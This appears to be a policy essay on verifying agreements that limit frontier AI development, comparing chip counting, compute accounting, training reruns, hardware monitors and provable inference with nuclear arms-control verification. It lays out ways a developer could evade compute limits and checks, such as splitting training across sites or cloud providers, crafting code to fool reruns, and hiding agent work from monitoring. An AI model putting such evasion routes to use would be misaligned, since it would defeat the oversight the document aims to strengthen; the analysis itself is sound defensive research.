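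AI companies could try to make a similar change deliberately, for instance by agreeing to do large training runs only at named sites and to serve customers from other sites. They would lose some flexibility, because companies like to move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. But heavy use of a training site would be much easier to interpret.

For rival companies, the line between work an agreement allows and work it forbids matters more than the line between military and civilian uses. Allowed and forbidden work use the same staff, code and models. On Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, an agreement that required inspectors to examine models would therefore be very hard to reach, but one that required them to count something simpler might not be.

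### Why writers turn to chips

Advanced AI chips are physical objects that cannot be copied, and training a frontier model takes a great many of them.

| Property | Plutonium | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | Only the first copy | Fairly, though companies own millions |
| Hard to hide | Yes | No | In large clusters, but not in small ones |
| Slow to make | Yes | Slow to train, quick to copy | Yes, and only a few firms can make them |
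| Tied to the danger | Closely | Closely | Loosely, and less so each year |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could record each new chip before it reached a customer. Baker points out that uranium comes from more scattered sources, so chips may be easier to control in this respect.

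The companies would need a common unit, because chips differ greatly in speed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the "H100-equivalent", the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at a standard level of precision. Any group of chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents would count as a covered cluster.

Once every chip has a serial number, inspectors can check a long list by examining a small random sample of the chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95). The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material.

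Sampling can only reveal listed chips that have gone missing, and today's list would have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, even a hundredth of those could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about ten months.

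Counting data centres would be worse than counting chips, because satellites and electricity records are much less useful for small sites. A hundred H100s, for example, fit in a shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips.

### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker carried out the fullest comparison with nuclear verification, mainly while working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study covers three types of nuclear agreement, each with a different thing to count. Non-proliferation treaties rely on accounts of uranium and plutonium. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited missiles, bombers and warheads. Test bans prohibit explosions, which a network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for by listening and sampling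 the air.

The strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure, but weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's original inspections, for example, missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The strongest systems have had few real tests, though, because states rarely tried to cheat under them.

Baker then considered why states might resist counting AI chips. They might fear for their secrets, object to the cost, or lack the legal powers and precedents. For each problem, Baker looked for a nuclear agreement that had overcome a problem at least as hard. For example, Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. Baker roughly calculated that inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification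 in 2022.

Baker concluded that, with the right preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would fall to levels that governments had managed before. Two preparations are necessary:

1. Engineers must develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing their owners' data.
2. Governments must set up an early, incomplete verification system, with powers and precedents that let them close its gaps quickly when the political will arises.

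The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then extended its inspections to all declared nuclear facilities, and later began to look for secret ones.

Neither preparation is complete. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the methods for controlling known chips as proposed but not finalised, and the White House Accord does not cover chips. Baker also limited the conclusion to AI development that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and assumed that ordinary chips would not provide a way round the rules.

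### What has changed since 2023

Companies no longer have to train a model in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained across many sites. A compute limit for each site would miss such a training run, so the limit has to apply to the company as a whole.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) suggests, based on simulations, that a determined developer could spread a very large run over many groups of chips, each too small to be covered by any existing or proposed register. The simulations extrapolate far beyond the largest published experiments. Spreading the run would also waste a good deal of compute, which helps verifiers because the developer would need more chips in total. Counting buildings therefore looks even less adequate, and Rahman recommends registers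 that follow individual chips, backed by whistleblowers and inspections. This is close to the accounting system Baker sketched.

Cloud computing separates the owner of a chip from its user. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a developer could divide a training run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold, much as criminals split cash deposits to avoid bank reports. A register of chip owners would not reveal this. The providers would have to report each customer's usage to someone who could add up the figures. The paper also takes seriously the sceptics' view that the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade.

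A company can also improve a model without a large training run. Post-training, the further training after a model's first long run, can add skills such as programming, and Rahman notes that it is easier to spread over several sites. A company can also let a model do more calculation on each problem, which can have the same effect as a larger training run. A compute limit that counts only training does not cover this extra calculation.

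Better algorithms are the biggest problem for a fixed compute limit. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the initial long training run falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years. Plutonium is a far steadier measure, because physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb.

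Baker's conclusion still holds for counting chips, which remain scarce and come from few factories. But the link between the number of chips and the danger has weakened, and experts disagree on where a limit should lie today. Koopmanschap and Barten list outright bans for four proposals, with thresholds from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousandfold range, whereas the IAEA's critics dispute a factor of eight at most.

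### Measurements that AI lacks

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that existing verification methods are adequate for AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and their paper is about military systems. They argue that arms treaties relied on physical measurements, which trained experts could check independently against objective standards.

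Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors told them apart without opening the missile, using a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent instrument for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

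Chips and electricity are as physical as missiles, and inspectors can measure them, which gives defenders of compute limits an answer to part of the objection. The neutron detector, however, identified a weapon that both sides already knew was dangerous. A chip count shows how much calculation a company could do, but the parties must still guess how dangerous the resulting model would be. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that depend on a model's abilities, such as the waiting period.

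### How small steps get around a compute limit

The agreement described earlier limits any one run to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sets up a register of runs above 10<sup>26</sup>. Suppose the companies chose the limit to prevent anyone from building a model that would have taken 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with the methods available at signing. Suppose also that, a year later, better algorithms can achieve the same result with a third of the FLOP.

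One company does a large training run just below the limit and registers it. It then improves the model with four runs on programming and research tasks, each too small to require registration.

| Step | FLOP used | Equivalent at signing |
|---|---|---|
| One large run | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Four runs of 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> each | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
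| Total | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The company has passed the level the agreement was meant to prevent, although no single run has broken the limit. This calculation holds only if the later runs are as useful per FLOP as the first and benefit equally from better algorithms. In practice, the later runs might help enormously with programming and hardly at all with anything else. If they helped less than the calculation requires, the company could make up some of the difference by letting the model work longer on each problem.

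The companies could close part of this gap by adding up all the training that goes into one model. The total of 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then exceed the limit. But they would have to decide which compute belongs to which model, such as whether to count an older model's compute if it wrote practice problems for the new one. A cap on each company's total training compute for the year would avoid that question. But it would restrict harmless small models, and inspectors would still have to separate training from customer traffic.

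Neither change deals with better algorithms. To keep pace with them, the companies would have to cut the limit by about two-thirds every year. After two years, the limit would be about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a training run that 10,000 chips could complete in about two months. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a site of that size is about the smallest that outsiders can detect fairly reliably, even when its owner doesn't try to hide it. Within a few years, then, the companies would have to choose between a limit they could verify and one that still covered the dangerous models.

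### Which provisions have something to count

Of the four sample provisions, only the compute limit has a good accountable item. Inspectors can count chips, and hours of chip use set an upper bound on the size of a run. The limit would need regular revision, and the agreement would have to cover rented chips and post-training.

When a technology falls in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate behaviour and watch for its effects, instead of limiting what anyone may possess. They admit that this allows a response only after harm has occurred. The other three provisions all regulate behaviour, and they differ in how much of that behaviour leaves evidence that can be counted.

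An agreement to test models before release resembles a nuclear test ban, because a release, like a nuclear explosion, is hard to keep secret. Rivals can count the models on sale and ask for a test certificate for each. However, they might discover that a certificate is missing only after customers have begun using the model.

AI agents are a poor item to count in internal monitoring. A company can start a thousand in seconds and stop them just as quickly, so a count is out of date almost at once. Chip time might be a partial substitute. If a company had to match every hour of chip use to a listed job, an unlisted group of agents would appear as unexplained hours, much as stolen plutonium appears as missing material. But a single agent uses too little chip time to stand out.

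The waiting period has no accountable item. Anyone can count 60 or 90 days, but there are no agreed units for a model's strength or the work it does. Inspectors would have to rely on the company's code records, which contain the secrets its rivals most want.

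## Showing compliance without giving away secrets

A company that opens its code records to prove compliance may lose more to the people reading them than it gains from the agreement. Governments face the same problem with their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control.

### Why an honest party may refuse inspectors

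An agreement needs enough transparency to reveal cheating. But the access that reassures a rival also lets it learn the honest party's weaknesses, which it can exploit in a later war. Coe and Vaynman argue that often no level of transparency is high enough to reveal cheating and low enough to keep those weaknesses hidden. They found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

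Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in the 1990s but kept obstructing inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein's government feared that inspections would help the United States attack Iraq. The fear was reasonable. In December 1998, within a day of the inspectors' departure, American and British forces began bombing Iraq, and their targets included the units that guarded Saddam. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

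The trade-off can prevent an agreement that both sides want, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 to each company, and a company gains 6 by cheating but loses 10 if caught. If inspectors catch a share *p* of violations, the expected loss from cheating is 10*p*, which cancels the gain once *p* reaches 60%. Suppose the inspections also leak secrets, and an honest company loses 12*p* as a result. At 60% detection, that loss is 7.2, more than the agreement is worth. If the companies could halve the leakage, the loss would fall to 3.6 and they could make a deal.

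| | Leaks cost 12*p* | Leaks cost 6*p* |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | 60% | 60% |
| Highest rate an honest company would accept | 42% | 83% |
| Cost of leaks at 60% detection | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Raising the penalty for exposure from 10 to 15 would also help, because inspectors would then need to catch only 40% of violations. Even with the original leakage, the loss from leaks would be 4.8, just low enough. But courts limit the damages a contract can impose, so reducing the leaks would probably help companies more.

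### Managed access and information barriers

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules let the inspected party shield unrelated secrets while inspectors check whether it is complying. In a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, log off its computers and shroud equipment with covers. It may restrict sample analysis to testing for chemicals listed in the treaty or their breakdown products, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. If a site has many sensitive buildings, the host may ask the inspectors to pick some at random instead of entering them all.

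A host that withholds something from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to address their concern another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let them look into a room from the doorway. An AI company could similarly hide the text of its code but show who changed each file and when. Since no state has demanded a challenge inspection, governments have tested these rules only in exercises.

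Some objects are too secret to show even in part. Radiation measurements of a nuclear warhead can reveal much about its design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning more. In this system, which engineers call an information barrier, a detector took the measurements, a computer compared them with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass, and a display showed only a green or a red light.

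Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host must be sure that it does not store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors that it does not show green regardless of what it measures. The parties can build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. Even so, no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to verify warheads.

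In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed checking a warhead with a measurement that contains no secret information about it. The host preloads sets of neutron detectors with the complement of the pattern that a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a warhead of the same design, the new counts fill the gaps and every detector reaches about the same total, while a fake leaves an uneven pattern. To deter the host from cheating, the inspectors choose at random which preloaded set to use on the suspect object and which to use on a warhead they trust. Glaser and colleagues took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which show that a claim is true and reveal nothing else.

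### Rerunning parts of a training run

An AI company under a compute limit might have to prove that a run in its register was as small as it claimed. It could do so with a training transcript:

1. At regular intervals, the company saves a snapshot of the weights. It gives a third party the snapshot's fingerprint, or hash, along with fingerprints of the code and data for the next segment of training.
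2. After the run, a checker picks some segments at random.
3. For each one, the company supplies the starting snapshot, code and data, and the checker confirms that they match the fingerprints.
4. The checker reruns the segment and compares the result with the next snapshot.

A match shows that this code and data turned one snapshot into the next, so the company can't disguise a large run by inventing records of a small one. If a run has 1,000 segments and the company has faked 5% of them, rerunning 60 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.95) and takes 6% of the run's compute. Dividing the run into 10,000 segments would reduce the compute needed to 0.6%, but the company would have to store ten times as many snapshots. A company might hide all the extra training inside one segment, so the checker should also rerun any segment in which the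 weights changed by an unusual amount.

The fingerprints reveal nothing about the model, but the checker handles the weights, the data and the code, which are most of what the company wants to protect. A rerun may also produce slightly different results, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The checker has to allow some margin for this, and a cheat could try to exploit it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, lists detecting code and data built to fool a partial rerun among the unsolved problems.

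No such check is in routine use. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, observe that rules based on training compute still depend on what developers report, because nobody has a technical tool for verifying training. As their title indicates, they think cryptography could provide one. A verifier with a zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would not need access to the weights.

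Reruns can confirm only the runs a company has declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, therefore combines them with compute accounting, which is similar to the way inspectors account for plutonium. The company logs the work of every chip, and checkers confirm a sample of the log. The company then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

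### Devices attached to chips

Checkers could rely less on the company's log if they had their own instruments in the data centre. The most ambitious design, FlexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. If someone opens the enclosure, the device destroys the chip. Comparing the snapshots with the job the owner declared would show whether the chip was running that job, and only the result would need to leave the data centre.

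Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. David (in Somerville) (2026) wrote in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready to deploy. David disclaims expertise, but this judgement matches the long list of open problems in the specialist literature.

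Baker and colleagues describe two other devices. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared job. Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use, which should match the work the company declared. A tap gives far more detail, but it intercepts pieces of the model. Engineers also still have to work out how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran nothing else. Companies could add some versions of both devices to existing hardware. The strongest taps would require new equipment around the chips, and each side would need to vet anything brought into the building.

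A simpler measure is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry written answers to customers, but it is too slow for the updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, each update takes two bytes per parameter, and the link carries one megabyte per second. One exchange would then take 23 days. If the company compressed the updates a hundredfold, an exchange would take less than six hours. A company willing to cheat slowly might accept that delay, so the limit on the link's speed would have to be tight.

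The limit lets a company prove, without showing inspectors any code, that chips set aside for customers aren't part of a large training run. Its main drawback is that the company can no longer switch those chips to training when customer demand falls. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could implement it with minor changes to existing technology. It looks like the most suitable of the chip-monitoring ideas for rivals that want to protect their methods.

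### A data centre that both sides trust

Reruns need a place where a checker can use a company's secrets but cannot take them away. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a scheme from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025). As a company computes, its hardware produces fingerprints of the data and results. The company later brings the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides guard, and the fingerprints show whether it has brought the right ones. Programs that both sides have inspected then check the computation and release only the result of that check.

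The checker may also have secrets. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that sees the questions beforehand can train its model to pass. In the neutral data centre, neither party would see the other's material. Harack points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas the parties can design a program to keep only what the job requires.

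The facility does not need to be enormous. Rerunning 0.6% of the largest run allowed under a limit of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, 1,000 chips could do that in about five weeks. Agreeing on who builds and guards the facility would be harder than buying the chips. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Harack expects a full system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

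A more modest version, confidential computing, already exists and is supported by recent Nvidia chips. It uses chip features to isolate a job so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read the data, and to certify which program ran. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have used this kind of technology to show that several organisations can inspect a program together and then run it on data that each keeps private.

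Harack considers confidential computing probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. If so, companies that mainly fear one another could start using it sooner than governments could. But the method requires trusting the chip's designer. If Anthropic ran a confidential check on Google's chips, it would depend on those chips to keep its secrets from Google, a competitor.

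### Proving which model gave an answer

A company could let outsiders test one model before release and then sell another, and neither declarations nor occasional inspections fully close this gap. The two models can differ even when no one intends to cheat. *DiFR* (2025) reports that some vendors serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use. A bug in Anthropic's own service also degraded its answers for weeks before anyone found it.

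On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published a prototype that addresses this problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. (Inference is the running of a trained model.) The prototype, FlashProve, works in two stages:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. This takes about 39 minutes for each model and covers roughly 16 million requests.
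2. For each request that it has to prove, the provider's chip produces a zero-knowledge proof that those weights generated that reply. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof without having the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single H100 chip proved about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The proof for each 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. At this speed, proving 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds of chip time, compared with 14.3 hours for the only earlier proof for the same model. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gave hundreds of seconds per query as typical for much smaller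 models.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead of proving an answer at about 72 times the normal chip time, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load tested. No company would accept that for every customer, but a checker can test a sample of replies. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that the system proves requests in batches after the model has answered them. The company therefore wouldn't have to know in advance which answers it would later have to prove. If 3,000 randomly chosen replies all passed, the checker could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of replies came from another model. One H100 could produce those proofs in about eight hours.

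Checkers could gather the sample by posing as ordinary customers, which would avoid exposing anyone else's conversations. If the outside testers had recorded the commitment for the model they examined, the proofs would link that model to the one on sale. A rival could check the proofs itself without learning anything about the weights.

FlashProve is not yet ready for this job, and Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while an AI agent can process many times that number in one task. A proof also identifies only the model, not the software around it. Anthropic wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

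Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of development, for example by confirming that chips are serving customers. Proofs for a sample of answers would not be enough, because a proof shows that a particular model produced some text, but not what the company's other chips were doing. The checker would still need compute accounting.

*DiFR* offers a cheaper alternative that adds nothing to the provider's costs. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model on the same input and compares the results, allowing for rounding. This works well if the model is open or the company trusts the auditor with its weights, but a company would not give a competitor a copy.

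### Replacing missing technology with physical access

Most of these tools need years of further work, but Scher and Thiergart think that countries could verify many AI agreements soon if they had the political will, because physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, a chip that reports its own location needs a secret key that its owner can't extract. Inspectors could instead begin immediately by visiting the data centre, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leaves.

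Between AI companies, human inspectors can replace verification technology for hardware but not for code. An inspector who counts Anthropic's chips learns how much computing capacity it has, which its landlords and suppliers partly know already. But checking training without a cryptographic proof requires an inspector to examine the training code, and that is the access companies most want to avoid giving. Companies therefore most need the technology for checks on training, where it is least mature.

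Baker and colleagues propose not to depend on any single method. Their 2025 scheme has six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. They designed it for states, and the layers vary in how well they suit companies:

| Layer | Evidence | Use between companies |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Promising, but some parties design the chips |
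| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Very detailed, so a leak would be costly |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Good, since they reveal activity but few ideas |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Available soon, with a neutral recipient and legal protection |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Available soon, though staff may give away trade secrets |
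| National intelligence | Information from human, cyber and signals sources | Not available to companies |

Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the first three layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Without the sixth, companies that made an agreement today could rely only on the other two, whistleblowers and interviews. Both depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so a small, loyal team could defeat them.

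Weaker safeguards may be enough for agreements between companies, at least if no government is helping a company to cheat. The scheme has to withstand states that are determined to hide violations and can use intelligence agencies and military laboratories to do so. A company has fewer resources for cheating, its staff can resign, and a court can order it to produce its records.

### When the reader is a competitor

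A competitor may be able to use a training idea within weeks because it already has the chips and the staff, whereas a foreign government that learned how a warhead worked would still need plutonium, factories and years of work to copy it. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained it. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method, which relied heavily on rewarding the model for correct answers that a computer could check. The central idea fits in a sentence, so an inspector could remember it without taking any files.

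This changes the invented example, in which leaks grew in proportion to detection. A single idea can escape on the first visit, however few violations the inspectors can catch. Suppose that letting anyone read the code adds 2 to a company's expected losses, on top of the 3.6 from other leaks. The total of 5.6 is again more than the agreement is worth. Shorter or rarer inspections would do little to reduce the extra loss, so the company has to keep the code away from human readers altogether. In November, Anthropic removed details of algorithmic progress from METR's report, which suggests how cautious companies already are.

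Even a narrow answer can reveal something if a company has to give it often. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images, hiring and publications. If a company had to confirm every week whether it was carrying out a run above the threshold, its rivals would soon know when the run ended and could guess when the next product would arrive. A quarterly answer would reveal less but leave a violation undetected for longer. Daley adds that a company must consider what a future AI system could infer from the stored reports.

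Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the parties can separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state. Companies may not need that level of protection, but they would have to test their system with competitors' engineers trying to extract the secrets.

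One way to filter what rivals learn is to disclose only totals. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work and publish the share used for each purpose. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without a pacing agreement and 20% with one. A rival would see those percentages but not the experiments behind them. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic version would not withstand serious cheating, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

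That may still be too much for a compute limit. If a company had a million chips and could hide the work of 6% of them, those 60,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about seven weeks, at the speed assumed earlier. The method is better suited to limiting a company's overall effort on more capable models than to ruling out one secret run.

To check compliance with the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, the companies could build an information barrier around the code records. Both sides would inspect a short program that searches the records for changes the new model made to its successor during that period. The program would run under confidential computing and display only "yes" or "no". A similar program could compare the list of running agents with the monitoring records and display the number of agents that have no monitoring record. Existing technology could probably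 support both programs, since they would search text rather than rerun a model.

Such a program is only as reliable as the records it searches. Fingerprinting the records regularly would show whether someone had rewritten an entry, but not whether the entry was true when the company made it. If an engineer asked the new model for an improvement and then typed it in under their own name, the display would still show "no".

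## Adequate verification

An engineer who retypes an AI model's suggestion under their own name could defeat most checks on the waiting period. Governments have signed arms treaties with similar gaps. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that, under START I, American agencies would have less than high confidence in their monitoring of spare mobile missiles, compliance with some cruise missile rules, and the number of warheads on some other missiles. The chief US negotiator and other officials still considered the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable". A major reason was that they thought Russia was neither able nor motivated to cheat.

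Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator in the Reagan administration, gave the best-known version of the American standard for verification. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, he said that if the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should find out "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Nitze called this effective verification, and earlier administrations had called much the same thing adequate verification. Testifying for the INF Treaty in 1988, he promised senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence" (quoted in Podvig and Woolf, 2019, *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*).

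The standard depends on how large a violation must be to matter, how soon it would give the violator an advantage, and what the other side could do about it. A country that could withstand a violation can therefore accept weaker verification. For example, a State Department report on New START, quoted in the Washington Times (2010), judged that Russian cheating would have little if any effect on America's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, because the United States had enough missiles, submarines and bombers.

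The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s failed this standard. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, notes that they limited the tonnage of warships but provided no reliable way to check it. Japan and Germany built ships well above their limits, and the other parties lacked the resolve to stop them.

### How the IAEA puts numbers on the standard

The IAEA's significant quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, set the size of a violation that matters. The agency also estimated how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, and set goals for detecting the diversion. The IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2001 gives both sets of figures:

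| Diverted material | Time needed to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Oxides and other unirradiated compounds of these | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goal for metal is looser than the standard seems to require. A state could have its bomb parts about three weeks before the IAEA expected to notice the loss, although it would still have to assemble the weapon. More frequent inspections would presumably have cost too much. The agency now tailors its inspections to each state, but its 2022 glossary keeps the same conversion times.

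The 2001 glossary also gives target probabilities of detection. When planning how much material to measure, inspectors aim for a 90% chance where they want a high probability and 20% where a low one is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit the number of discrepancies they have to investigate.

### What size of violation matters to a rival

A company that breaks the waiting period gains time. Suppose its new model lets researchers work 50% faster than the old one did. After 60 days of forbidden use, the company is 30 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The lead depends heavily on how useful the new model is:

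| Extra research speed | Lead after 30 days | Lead after 60 days | Lead after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| 50% | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 100% | 30 days | 60 days | 90 days |

If the companies decided that a 30-day lead was their significant quantity, they would have 60 days to detect a violation at the middle speed and only 30 at the highest. At the lowest speed, no violation of the waiting period would matter. But the IAEA's conversion times come from chemistry and engineering, while nobody knows in advance how a new model will affect research. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could give only a wide range for the company's overall speed-up. A cautious agreement would therefore plan for a fast payoff.

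Nitze's standard measures the advantage gained by cheating, so it suits some promises better than others. A training run above the compute limit takes weeks and brings in no revenue until the company uses or sells the model, so rivals have some time to react. An untested model can cause harm on the day of its release, so verifiers need to see the test results before then. A company that fails to monitor its agents gains almost no lead, but one of those agents could attack someone else's computers within hours. For internal monitoring, the companies would do better to measure the possible harm.

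### What a rival could do about it

The quickest response is to match the violation. A rival that is holding back a strong model could start using it the same day, which would stop the cheat's lead from growing. But a rival without such a model could not respond this way, and matching the violation would mean both companies were doing what they had agreed not to do. Leaving the agreement has the same drawback, and might suit a cheat that wanted to be free of it.

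If a rival published evidence of cheating, the accused company could lose customers and staff. But the rival would have to avoid exposing an informant or revealing trade secrets, and the accused company would surely dispute the accusation. A regulator can demand records, but the fines in California's safety law are trivial compared with the value of a month's lead in the AI industry.

The United States could wait years for a Soviet explanation because it had thousands of warheads in reserve. An AI company that has fallen a month behind may have no comparable protection, so it needs to detect violations earlier than the United States did.

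### The odds of catching a violation in time

Suppose a company has 20 sites, and at one of them it is secretly using its new model to help build the next. Each quarter, inspectors visit two of the sites, chosen at random, and they always recognise the violation if they visit the right one. Their chance of catching it in any one quarter is 2 in 20, or 10%, which is half of what the IAEA calls a low probability of detection. Over four quarters, the chance rises to about 34% (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>).

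The yearly figure is of little use here because the waiting period lasts at most 90 days. On a later visit, inspectors might still find old evidence in the code records, but the company would already have its lead. To reach 90% within one quarter, the inspectors would have to visit 18 of the 20 sites.

An evaluator who works inside the company does much better. With a 3% chance of noticing the violation each day, the evaluator has about a 90% chance of catching it within 75 days (1 − 0.97<sup>75</sup>). The chance of detection passes 50% on day 23, by which time a company working 50% faster would have gained less than 12 days. The 3% is an assumption, and no one has measured the real figure.

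Both calculations are also too optimistic because they assume that each quarter or day brings an independent chance of detection. Whatever hides a violation one day will probably hide it the next. Suppose half of all violators do the forbidden work through outside cloud accounts that the evaluator never sees, and the evaluator has a 6% daily chance of catching each of the others. The chance of catching any given violator is still 3% on the first day, but it is only about 50% after 75 days and would hardly rise after that.

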